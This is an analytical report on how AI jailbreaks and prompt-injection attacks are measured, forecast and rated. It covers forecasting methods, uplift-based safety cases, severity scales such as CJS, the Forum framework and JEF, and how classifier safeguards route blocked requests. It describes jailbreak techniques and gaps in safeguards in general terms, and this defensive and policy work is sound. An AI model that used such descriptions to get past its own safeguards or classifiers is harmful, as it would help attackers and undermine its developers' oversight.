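Opus 4.5 is the most instructive case. With the strongest safeguards of November 2025, its rate was about 1% at the time and 16.7% on the new test. Anthropic also changed the grader and the model's reasoning settings between the two tests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large most likely reflects stronger attacks. The November figure of 1% was true of one collection of attacks, even if users read it as the chance that any attack would succeed. The zeros of August 2026 call for the same caution, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces a model newer than any in the table.

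All these rates measure how often an attack succeeds once the agent has encountered it. (From November 2025 onwards, Anthropic counts only attacks that reach the model, since an agent sometimes never opens the page containing the attack.) A user's risk also depends on how often the agent encounters attacks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one page in 10,000 carries an attack and that an agent reads 10,000 pages a year. At a success rate of 0.3%, the user's yearly risk is about 0.3%, which many people would accept. Across a million such users, there would be about 3,000 successful attacks a year. Anthropic reports that the successful attacks it recorded against Fable 5 were all in low-severity scenarios, which helps in estimating the damage, but it doesn't estimate how common attacks are on the real web. It wrote in 2025 that internal tests can't reproduce the full complexity of real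 browsing, and gave that as a reason for running the pilot.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A test of a few hundred prompts can't directly reveal a failure that happens once in a million requests, and popular models answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, proposed a way to extrapolate from small tests to such rare failures. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, a prompt that it refuses nearly every time may still produce a harmful answer once in ten thousand tries. The researchers call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. It is much more informative than a single pass or fail because it distinguishes a prompt that produces a harmful answer once in a thousand tries from one that does so once in a billion, even if the model refused both in the test.

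The method has five steps.

1. Draw a test set of prompts, perhaps 1,000, from the same source as the prompts expected in deployment.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability p, either by sampling many answers or by computing how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the tiny values.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, predicts a line of this kind for many distributions.
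5. Extend the line. In a deployment of n prompts the worst should sit near the point where S(ψ) = 1/n, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Converting that score back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)) gives the forecast for the most dangerous prompt.

The researchers also use the forecast tail to calculate the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour when each runs once: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is the repeated-attempts formula with a separate probability for each prompt. If 500,000 prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance, the aggregate risk is about 39%.

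To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results on up to 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off, though the probabilities involved were very small. Underestimating the risk is the dangerous kind of error because it gives a developer false confidence. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the tail method.

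Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence as an easily computed proxy for harmful answers in general. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated harm. The forecasts in that experiment were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, and three times out of four they correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

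The method fits some redeployment decisions well. A developer that has withdrawn a model has logs of real requests, and Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage. The developer could run the logged attempts many times against the repaired safeguards and forecast the worst prompt in the next month's traffic. Step 1 is the weak point, because the researchers studied prompts from a fixed source and attackers who don't adapt, whereas someone who finds the old technique blocked will look for a new one. They also forecast across at most three orders of magnitude, and a line fitted to ten points would have to hold over a much wider range to reach billions of requests.

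Several successors have improved parts of the procedure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) replaces the fixed sentence. It steers a model towards harmful answers to collect enough of them, then uses these samples to estimate how often the unsteered model would produce such answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of individual rare events directly, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast how risk grows with scale. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the forecasts to agents and trains them so that a small set of tasks predicts their worst case on a larger one. The most recent, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), doesn't require access to a model's internal probabilities, but its experiments on 12 models concerned excessive use of computing resources,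 not jailbreaks. It also notes that OpenAI's simulation of deployment, which estimates how common a behaviour will be among realistic prompts, loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough. These methods give better estimates of how a model responds to a given supply of inputs, but testers still have to assume what inputs attackers will supply.

### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

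In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) consider a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They measure the safeguards by how much extra time an attacker has to spend, whereas a notice typically gives the share of requests the safeguards block.

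First, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. The developer then pays people, called a red team, to attack its safeguards and try to get the model to answer those requests. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be with no safeguards). Plotting requests answered against hours spent gives a curve for each red team member.

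The developer measures account bans separately, because constant bans would leave testers little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their score. A second red team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open another account. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them to longer efforts.

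An "uplift model" turns these hours into risk. With no AI model available, the expected yearly damage is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of serious attempts per year, D the average damage if one succeeds, f(t) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to work, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. Experts estimate all four. Access to a model without safeguards raises p(t), because the attacker gets further in the same time. Safeguards stretch the timeline again. If an attacker makes Q requests per day, r requests take r/Q days on the unprotected model and r/Q + E(r) days on the protected one, where E(r) is the time spent on evasion. The developer recalculates R with the stretched timeline and subtracts the risk that existed with no model at all. The difference is the model's contribution.

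Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plot needs 200 requests. At ten a day, this takes 20 days with an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards adds 40 days. If 60% of would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 60, the safeguards cut the number who complete the requests by a factor of twelve. Every request still eventually succeeds, so a block rate can't measure this reduction.

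The developer keeps testing after release and commits to correcting any rise in risk within a month, by restricting access if necessary. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak appearing overnight. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to carry out a plot. The three-month figure depends on illustrative parameters, but the simulation shows how a company could justify a repair deadline or leaving a model online during a repair.

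The same framework would make a redeployment notice more informative. A newly discovered jailbreak lowers E(r), and a repair raises it again. A developer could publish how long its testers needed to complete a harmful task before the discovery, with the jailbreak, and after the repair.

The uplift model fits the Fable 5 case less well. It covers novices who work for at least two weeks, whereas the Commerce Department's letter was concerned with foreign military intelligence, whose staff have both expertise and money. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach struggles where a few requests suffice for serious harm, because the developer would have no time to respond, and where there are many routes to harm, because no set of requests could represent them all. Finding and exploiting software flaws arguably has both problems. They also acknowledge that several of the model's assumptions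 are false, such as a fixed number of attempts per year and attackers who would make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. A developer can compensate by choosing values that overstate the risk, but they warn that too much caution would "cry wolf". They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but still think it is generally more helpful than having none. That seems right for comparing two sets of safeguards, where many of the errors cancel out, but is harder to accept for an absolute figure, because a and D are expert guesses and the result is proportional to both.

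### Why notices stop at a block rate

A developer can measure a block rate in a few days by running a list of prompts on its own model, but this doesn't measure the probability of exploitation, which depends on what people outside the company do. For software flaws, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates that probability using data on past attacks. The corresponding data for jailbreaks is mostly in each company's private logs.

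The estimate also depends on which event is being forecast. For a model with millions of users, the probability that somebody gets one answer the safeguards should have blocked is close to 100%, and publishing that figure would help nobody. The probability of a disaster is presumably very small, and no existing test could measure it precisely. A forecast of an event between these two would be more useful to customers and officials, such as the probability that someone uses the technique within 30 days to get help that weaker models can't give.

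Companies probably also have self-interested reasons for publishing block rates rather than the likelihood of exploitation. If a developer publishes a 2% chance of exploitation and then suffers an attack, it will look wrong even if the estimate was sound. It avoids that risk by reporting that it blocks 99% of attempts using one technique, because an attack using another technique wouldn't contradict that figure.

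For a known technique, a company could still justify an estimate. It can search its logs for requests that resemble the technique, test the repaired safeguards on those requests and on new variants, and multiply the number of requests by the upper bound on the success rate from the trials. If 2,000 such requests arrive each month and the bound is 1%, no more than about 20 a month should get through. The company can then use its comparison with weaker models to estimate how many of those 20 could matter. The estimate would be a range for a stated period, and would hold only while attackers kept to the technique and its tested variants.

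Nobody can derive a comparable figure for a jailbreak that no one has found yet. Hours of unsuccessful testing give a rough lower bound on the effort needed to find one, but experts have to judge how many people will make that effort and what they would do with the result. They can still express that judgement as a probability, as forecasters in other fields do, provided the company also publishes its assumptions about how many attackers there will be, how many attempts each will make, and how quickly it will notice a jailbreak. A reader who thinks the company has underestimated the number of attackers could then change that number and recalculate.

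## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

In its redeployment notice, Anthropic proposed four criteria for grading jailbreaks but didn't grade the Amazon technique. In early July 2026, it turned the criteria into a draft scoring system, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with its Glasswing partners. Anthropic wants developers and governments to have consistent terms for the risk a particular jailbreak poses. They had no such terms in June, when Anthropic called the Amazon finding minor and officials treated it as a national security threat.

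The scale is a draft and covers only jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the large AI developers support, released another draft scheme with closely related axes.

### Anthropic's draft scale

A grader scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores. The total places the jailbreak at one of five levels: CJS-0 (None, or Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) or CJS-4 (Critical). The table combines Anthropic's definitions with Resilient Cyber's summary of what scores low and high.

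| Axis | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have | Existing tools or weaker models give the same help | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused (4, the maximum) |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or attack types the technique works on | A single vulnerability (0) | Many different targets or attack types |
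| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential (0) | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be (full score) |

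Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. If a jailbroken model produces 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only an expert can tell which three are real, the capability gain is lower because the attacker still needs that expertise. But the technique may score high on ease of weaponization if anyone can get those 50 results with a single prompt.

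The breadth score counts only cyber tasks. So a universal jailbreak that also unblocks answers about chemical and biological weapons, like the early ChatGPT jailbreak that CNAS describes, gets no extra points for those answers.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means three, a Critical jailbreak is 27 times as serious as a Low one, and if it means five, 125 times. Adding scores on such a scale is roughly like multiplying the quantities behind them, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The exception is when one of the factors is zero, which makes the product zero but may still leave a large sum. A technique that gave attackers nothing new could therefore still score points for being public, broad and easy to use. Anthropic prevents this with a separate rule that the grader stops and records CJS-0 if capability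 gain is 0.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a harmless SQL injection demonstration like those in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

The total is a floor. Graders may raise the level if they think the rubric understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic suggests three reasons for raising it:

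- The jailbreak has produced something severe enough to demand a response by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no repair available in the near term.
- The jailbreak combines with other unrepaired findings to create a materially greater risk.

This one-way rule helps when a company grades a jailbreak of its own product, because the company can't cite context to lower an embarrassing score. The protection is limited, however, because capability gain is itself a matter of judgement, and a developer that persuades itself that the gain is 0 rather than 1 lowers the rating before the floor is set. The draft also doesn't make clear whether a grader may raise a jailbreak from CJS-0, since scoring stops there.

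### The same output at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, which many Java programs use to record events. The flaw became public in December 2021 and received the maximum CVSS score of 10.0, according to Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?*.

A jailbreak's severity depends partly on what attackers' other tools can already do. Suppose someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and it finds Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw then, so the attacker gains a great deal and the jailbreak rates as severe. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds Log4Shell in the same way, the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

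A CVSS base score describes the flaw in the software, so it doesn't depend on which tools attackers already have. Log4Shell, for example, is as damaging to an unpatched server as it ever was, whether or not scanners can find it. A CJS rating describes what the jailbroken model adds to an attacker's existing tools, so it means little without its date and a list of the tools the grader used for comparison.

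The example also shows why Anthropic lets graders raise a rating. A jailbreak that found only Log4Shell would score 0 on breadth, and also 0 on discoverability if the person who discovered the jailbreak kept it confidential. The total could then seem low for a jailbreak that had exposed a large part of the world's servers.

A gain of zero is much easier to establish than a large one. A single scanner that detects the flaw shows that attackers didn't need the model. To show a large gain, a grader in December 2021 would have had to establish that no available tool could detect the flaw. Anthropic could assume this for a hypothetical example, but a grader with a few days to assess a real jailbreak couldn't.

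### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 keeps Anthropic's general approach but changes how the scores combine. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the framework is meant to be a common method for measuring the severity of attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards, so that developers can identify which vulnerabilities need attention. Graders judge severity by capability gain and scope, and likelihood by ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that graders score each of the four from 0 to 3, and that capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling.

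| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Forum's framework, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | Capability gain; breadth of capability gain | Severity: capability gain; scope |
| How readily attackers can use it | Ease of weaponization; discoverability | Likelihood: ease of deployment; ease of discovery |
| Top score for capability gain | 4 | 3 |
| Role of capability gain | A score of 0 ends the grading; otherwise it is one of four scores in a sum | Floor and ceiling for the rating |
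| Baseline | Tools available at the time of assessment | Also moves over time |
| Status | Early draft, open to feedback | Open to comments until 21 December 2026 |

The ceiling limits a jump in ratings that the July draft allows. Under that draft, a public technique that works on the first try and applies to dozens of tasks is rated CJS-0 if its capability gain is 0. If a grader changes the gain to 1, all the points from the other three axes count, and the rating could rise by more than one level. With a ceiling, a small gain caps the rating, however widely the technique has spread.

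The floor protects against the opposite error by keeping the rating serious for any technique that gives attackers a very large gain, even if it is secret and hard to use. In the July draft, a serious rating for such a technique depended partly on somebody deciding to raise the score.

These changes make capability gain even more important, and developers and governments are more likely to disagree about it than about any other axis. The Forum reportedly advises against relying on the framework while it is open for comment.

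### Grading the Amazon finding

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique has a capability gain of 0 because weaker models could do the same work. That makes it CJS-0, and the ceiling in the Forum's framework keeps its rating at the lowest level.

But the gain may have been small rather than zero. Mitchell writes that a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires. Anthropic's notice doesn't rule out that the weaker models needed many attempts or hints. If they did, an attacker saves some effort by using Fable, and a gain of 1 is also a reasonable assumption.

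The grader also has to score the other axes. The technique found several vulnerabilities, so its breadth is above 0, but it yielded an exploit for only one of them. The evidence on ease of weaponization is mixed. Anyone can present a security review as repair work, but the researchers needed what Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026), calls "a multistep and manual process" to turn the results into test scripts. Some of that work required knowledge of security rather than skill with language models, so under Anthropic's definitions it should probably lower the score for capability gain rather than the score for ease of weaponization.

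Discoverability is even harder to rate. In mid-June, the technique met Anthropic's description of a 0, because Amazon had reported it but hadn't published its paper. It arguably also met the description of a full score, because a programmer might use the same wording by accident. By 22 June, Moussouris had described the method publicly, so it deserved a full score on either reading.

The table sets out both assumptions. Its numerical scores are illustrative and neither Anthropic nor the Forum has endorsed them.

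| | Anthropic's account | A small real gain |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 1 |
| Breadth or scope | Makes no difference | Low, but above 0 |
| Ease of weaponization or deployment | Makes no difference | Middling |
| Discoverability or ease of discovery | Makes no difference | High once the method was public |
| Anthropic's draft | CJS-0 | At least CJS-1, and possibly higher |
| Forum's framework | Bottom of the range | Low, because the gain caps it |

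Mitchell reports that only a score of 0 counts as informational, so CJS-1 must start just above 0. A single point on one axis can therefore determine whether a finding needs grading, and if it does, its level depends on three further judgements.

If administration officials were right that the workaround unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, the capability gain would be at or near the maximum, the breadth would be high, and the technique would probably be rated Critical. The published evidence doesn't support that rating, but it doesn't establish CJS-0 for the technique as a whole either, because Anthropic describes no test on harder code.

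The scale would still have been useful in June, mainly because it would have shown Anthropic and the government that they disagreed about capability gain, though the rating itself would not have settled the disagreement.

Neither scheme measures what defenders lose if the developer blocks the technique, so two jailbreaks at the same CJS level may call for quite different repairs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies to weigh the benefits to defenders, since many cyber capabilities serve both attackers and defenders.

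### A scale without a baseline

0DIN, which analyses jailbreaks and handles their disclosure, has a scoring system that ignores capability gain altogether. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* presents the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF) as an answer to the same need that CVSS met in software, a common language for deciding which reports to deal with first. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula in the form of a worked example:

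JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.30 × RT + 0.30 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors that the technique affects, and BM is the share of tested models. RT is the share of forbidden subjects an attacker can redirect the technique to, with 0 for a technique that works on only one. FD, or fidelity, measures how much of the prohibited content the model produces. In the example, a technique affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and reaches 80% fidelity. The four weighted terms are 0.15, 0.105, 0.2 and 0.24, which gives a score of 6.95 out of 10.

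Testers can measure all four quantities by running prompts, and two testers with the same prompts and models should get similar answers. This is an advantage over capability gain, which requires an opinion about what attackers could have done without the jailbreak. JEF now has seven scoring attributes, for subjects such as illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats and copyright violations, according to *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026). Each attribute produces a fidelity score from 0 to 100 that feeds into the overall result. Thal doesn't name cyberattacks as a category, so a grader would probably need to add a module before scoring the Amazon finding.

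JEF's weakness is that it scores dangerous answers and merely forbidden ones the same way. If every answer were in a school textbook, a technique that worked with full fidelity on every vendor, model and subject would still score 10 on JEF, but it would be rated CJS-0. A technique that works perfectly but affects only one vendor in five and one model in ten, and can't be redirected, would score 3.65 even if its answer were an exploit for a flaw that no other tool could find.

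The two approaches also treat shared flaws in opposite ways. A technique that works on several companies' models earns a higher JEF score, because more companies have to fix the flaw. On the CJS scale, this may reduce the capability gain, because an attacker who can already get the same help from one company's model gains less from another's. JEF is better suited to deciding whom to warn, and CJS to deciding whether one company should withdraw its model.

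### Companies as their own graders

A developer will usually be the first to grade a jailbreak of its own model, using a scale that it helped to write. A Resilient Cyber essay compares this to the way some software vendors maintain their own vulnerability scores, and would prefer a body with wider membership. It favours OWASP, a software security organisation whose AI Vulnerability Scoring System is at version 0.8 and also covers problems such as data poisoning and misaligned agents. Its founding members include people from NIST, the National Security Agency and several AI companies, including Anthropic. The essay's author is also a founding member and admits to bias.

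Moving the work from Anthropic to the Frontier Model Forum only partly answers this objection. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's executive director described it as industry-supported and listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. As rivals, these firms have some reason to challenge each other's lenient scores, but they also share an interest in a scale on which few jailbreaks justify taking a product offline.

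A published rubric offers some protection because outsiders can dispute a particular score instead of arguing about whether a flaw is "minor". They can do this only if the developer publishes all four scores, the comparison tools and the evidence, since they can't tell from the level alone which judgement produced it. Even then, honest graders will disagree on scores, as professional users of CVSS do.

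Government testers could produce a second rating, but nobody outside government can tell whether the US government uses either scale. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models by the start of August 2026, but it was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A company could therefore rate its next jailbreak carefully and find that officials used different standards.

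### The dispute over the baseline

Under both schemes, a capability that attackers can already get elsewhere does not raise a jailbreak's severity rating. The company with the weakest safeguards can therefore lower the ratings for jailbreaks of every other company's models.

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, has measured how much safeguards differ between models. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports that its testers needed about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on over three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The testers combined publicly documented techniques, so the $14,200 figure applies only to a basic search, and a better one might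 succeed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

An attacker who can jailbreak one model for $58 gains little from jailbreaking a second that gives the same help. Anthropic's approach is correct about that attacker. FAR.AI doesn't dispute this reasoning but draws a different conclusion from it, that "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model" (the subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

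Ratings based on capability gain can miss a large combined risk when two companies have equivalent flaws at once. Suppose two models can write a dangerous exploit, no other tool can, and each model has a working jailbreak. Each company compares its model with the other's, finds a capability gain of 0 and leaves its model online. Both ratings are accurate, yet attackers keep an ability they would lose if both companies fixed their models.

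Anthropic's definition is unclear about whether a rival model counts as an existing tool if an attacker has to jailbreak it first. Excluding such models would solve the problem of the two companies but would overstate what an attacker gains in practice. A developer could publish two scores, one measured against freely available tools and one against everything attackers can reach, including jailbroken models. If the second score were 0 and the first were not, readers would know that the low rating depended on another developer's unfixed flaw.

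FAR.AI's cost figures measure how easily a model's safeguards fail, not how useful the jailbroken model's help is, so they don't show how far Grok has lowered the baseline for Fable. A model that is cheap to jailbreak may still be much worse than Fable at finding software flaws. Abilities that only the strongest model has stay above the baseline, however badly other companies protect their models.

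The baseline rises over time, though. The Frontier Model Forum expects that cyber capabilities considered advanced today may become commonplace. As in the Log4Shell example, a jailbreak rated CJS-4 this year could be rated CJS-0 in two years for the same output. That is reasonable when a company is deciding whether withdrawing one model would help. But a series of ratings can't show whether the world is becoming safer, because ratings could fall steadily while attackers' abilities grew.

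### Findings that combine

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that narrow jailbreaks are still dangerous in high-risk fields. They cite the government's action against Fable 5, which shows how officials reacted to a narrow jailbreak but not how much harm such a jailbreak can do.

Software security has better evidence for their point. SC Media's commentary *Stop patching by score* describes two flaws in Cisco equipment. One let an attacker without a login create a privileged local account. The other, with a CVSS score of 7.2 (High but not Critical), let anyone with such an account take complete control of the system. Each score was accurate for its own flaw, but neither reflected the full control an outsider could gain by combining the two.

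Jailbreaks can combine in a similar way. One jailbreak might get a model to find a flaw and another might get a model to write the exploit, even though each scores low on breadth. The models used may also come from different companies, as when the outside testers of Fable 5.1 used a second model for the critical steps of an attack.

Anthropic's third reason for raising a rating covers this, provided that the grader knows about the other findings. Graders are likely to know about findings from their own company, but whether they know about those from other companies depends on sharing. The Frontier Model Forum has set up a way for its members to exchange information about threats, but xAI, whose Grok was the cheapest to jailbreak in FAR.AI's test, isn't among the six members it lists.

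SC Media's commentary proposes recording what an attacker needs before using a flaw and what they have afterwards. Recording both would also improve jailbreak ratings, because graders could see when one technique gives an attacker what another requires. This would be most useful for findings rated CJS-0, because the July draft ends the assessment of these findings before anyone has considered combining them with other techniques.

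### Ease and probability

The Forum's "likelihood" scores rank jailbreaks by how easy they are to find and use. They don't give the probability that someone will use a jailbreak; estimating that would require a time period and an estimate of how many people would try. A jailbreak that scores 2 isn't necessarily twice as likely to be used as one that scores 1, and two jailbreaks with the same scores may attract very different numbers of attackers.

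Log4Shell shows that attackers can start exploiting a flaw far more often even when it is about as easy to exploit as before. Kenna Security counted likely successful exploitations each day in December 2021, and Dark Reading published the figures: 46 on Saturday the 11th, 767 on Monday and 28,313 on Thursday, a rise of more than 600-fold in five days. Kenna also gave Log4Shell a risk score of 87 out of 100, based partly on what attackers were doing at the time, and only 0.4% of more than 165,000 known flaws scored that high. The flaw already had the maximum CVSS severity score, which couldn't reflect these daily changes.

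One advantage of the Forum's approach is that a grader can judge ease on the day someone reports a jailbreak, before any record of attacks exists. Ease also affects the probability of exploitation, since people can't use a technique they can't find. A ranking by ease is probably good enough for deciding which reports to investigate first.

The word "likelihood" is still unfortunate, because a developer who printed the score in a redeployment notice could appear to have estimated the chance of exploitation. "Ease of use" would describe the score better. The label matters more if governments attach consequences to the ratings. Resilient Cyber reports that the US cyber agency CISA has replaced federal patching requirements based on CVSS with a decision framework called SSVC, after years of criticism that CVSS ignores whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. An official who ordered a model's withdrawal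 because a jailbreak was rated, say, CJS-3 would be using the approach CISA has abandoned for software, unless the developer also supplied log evidence of how many people had tried the technique.

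## Describing the safeguards and what they cost users

The classifier that Anthropic built to stop the Amazon technique has applied to all of Fable 5's users since 1 July 2026, though hardly any of them would have tried the technique. For these users, the most practical part of a redeployment notice is the description of the safeguards, which should explain which requests the model won't answer and what happens to those requests instead.

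### The path of a request

When a programmer asks Fable 5 to look for security flaws in some code, classifiers check the conversation. Anthropic has described this check in most detail for the successor model, Fable 5.1, and Fable 5's classifiers probably work in much the same way. According to Anthropic, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a language model trained as a classifier, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block the conversation. This presumably saves money, since the larger classifier runs on only part of the traffic.

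Anthropic trained the classifier on a collection of forbidden exchanges, then added imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most and attacks written by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks because they make widespread abuse possible.

If the request passes, Fable 5 answers it unless its safety training leads it to decline. The classifiers also check what the model writes, so they can block a response even when the request looked harmless.

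When a request is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers it and a notice tells the user so. Companies that build products on Fable 5 usually connect through an API, an interface for other programs. According to Fable 5's system card (Anthropic, 2026), the API by default blocks the request and returns a reason, without passing it to another model. The developer has to switch on the fallback or write one. The redeployment notice omits this and says that blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so a business that relied on it could have expected weaker answers and received failed requests. On its page for Fable 5.2, Anthropic still tells API customers to configure the fallback themselves.

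The fallback limits harm because an attacker whose request is diverted gets only what Opus 4.8 could already provide. In Anthropic's tests on hacking tasks, the classifiers fired so consistently that the company considers Fable 5.1 nearly identical to Opus 4.8 at these tasks, though this would no longer be true if attackers could get past the classifiers.

Anthropic also keeps traffic for 30 days and checks it for misuse. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists the purposes as catching new jailbreaks and abuse spread over many requests, and reducing false positives. These checks cover a gap in the classifiers, because a plan split into harmless-looking pieces is hard to recognise one conversation at a time. Business customers lose some privacy, though Anthropic says it logs all human access to the data and doesn't train new models on it.

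In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a system that will let business customers keep these records in their own cloud storage. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the model without Anthropic keeping any records, which presumably leaves Anthropic with fewer records to search when it investigates a new jailbreak.

### Four categories of use

Anthropic published the categories its cyber classifiers are trained to distinguish in July, after the model's return.

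| Category | Example | What the classifiers are meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a system to find its weaknesses | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
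| Benign use | Debugging | Allow; most blocks are errors |

Anthropic sorts activities by how useful they are to attackers compared with defenders. Some prohibited techniques, such as evading detection software, are regularly used by defenders, but Anthropic blocks these techniques because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm. High-risk work is harder to judge because the same action can be a crime or legitimate professional work, depending on whether the system's owner agreed to it. The classifier's only input is the conversation, where a criminal can claim permission as easily as a professional can.

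Anthropic considers finding a vulnerability low-risk if other widely available models or tools could find the flaw. If they couldn't easily find it, Anthropic calls the work "high-uplift" and wants to block it.

This division follows the potential harm closely, but it is awkward to apply because a request's category depends on what the model finds. A programmer who asks Fable 5 to check a file doesn't know whether it contains a routine mistake or a flaw that only a top expert would spot. A classifier that reads the request before the model examines the code can't determine this either. The category can also change as other models improve, as a severity rating can.

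For Fable 5.1, Anthropic adopted a much clearer distinction. The model may look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. Defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the binary. But anyone can read the code of open-source software, so attackers and defenders get the same help with it under the new rule, including with difficult flaws that Anthropic had wanted to keep out of reach in July. Anthropic still blocks the next step, writing an exploit.

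The July document also lists fraud without malware, cheating in games and getting round captchas as outside the cyber classifiers' scope, though other classifiers block some of these. Anthropic doesn't try to stop people from tricking Claude into revealing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, because Anthropic publishes those instructions. Extracting them wouldn't count as a failure of these safeguards, even if someone called it a jailbreak.

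### The safety margin

Classifiers block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones, and a developer can choose which mistake is more common. Anthropic illustrates this with a diagram that arranges requests from clearly harmless to clearly harmful and marks where the classifiers start blocking. That boundary is well inside the harmless region, which creates a safety margin. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

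The invented example below shows the drawbacks of such a choice. A classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks. On one day it receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks and 9,900 are harmless.

| Block everything scoring above | Attacks blocked | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 20 | 99 (1%) | 55% |
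| 50 | 95 | 5 | 990 (10%) | 91% |
| 30 | 99 | 1 | 2,970 (30%) | 97% |

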